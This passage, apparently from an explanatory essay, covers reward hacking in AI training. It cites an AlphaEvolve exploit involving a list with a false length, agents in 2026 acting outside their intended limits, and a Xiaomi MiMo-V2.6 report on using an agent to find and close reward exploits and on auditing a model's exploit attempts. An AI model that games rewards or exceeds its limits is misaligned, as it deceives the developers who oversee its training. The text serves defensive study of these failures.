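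The third objection is that the designer may miss some exploits. AlphaEvolve's users did not foresee an exploit that used a list with a false length, although experts had catalogued common exploits and given them to the model that inspected each set-up. In 2026, agents under evaluation acted outside their intended limits. A list of forbidden actions becomes a weaker restriction as the agent gets better at finding actions that are not on it.

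Designers can use one agent's ability to find gaps to close them before another agent exploits them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's language-model team, describes how the developers prepared environments for training a model on programming and other tasks. They removed leftover material that could give away solutions and blocked network access. They then had a separate agent look for remaining ways to earn a reward without doing the work, and it found many that the clean-up procedures did not cover. The team closed these and repeated the search until the agent found no more.

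The model kept changing during training and could learn exploits that the earlier agent had not found, so the team continued to audit its attempts. The rate of confirmed exploits stayed below 2 per cent throughout training, but with about 25,000 attempts per training step, even a 1 per cent rate would produce some 250 exploits per step. The team gave no reward for confirmed exploits in the programming tasks it graded during training. An exploit that the audit missed would still have earned a reward, and training would then have made it more common.
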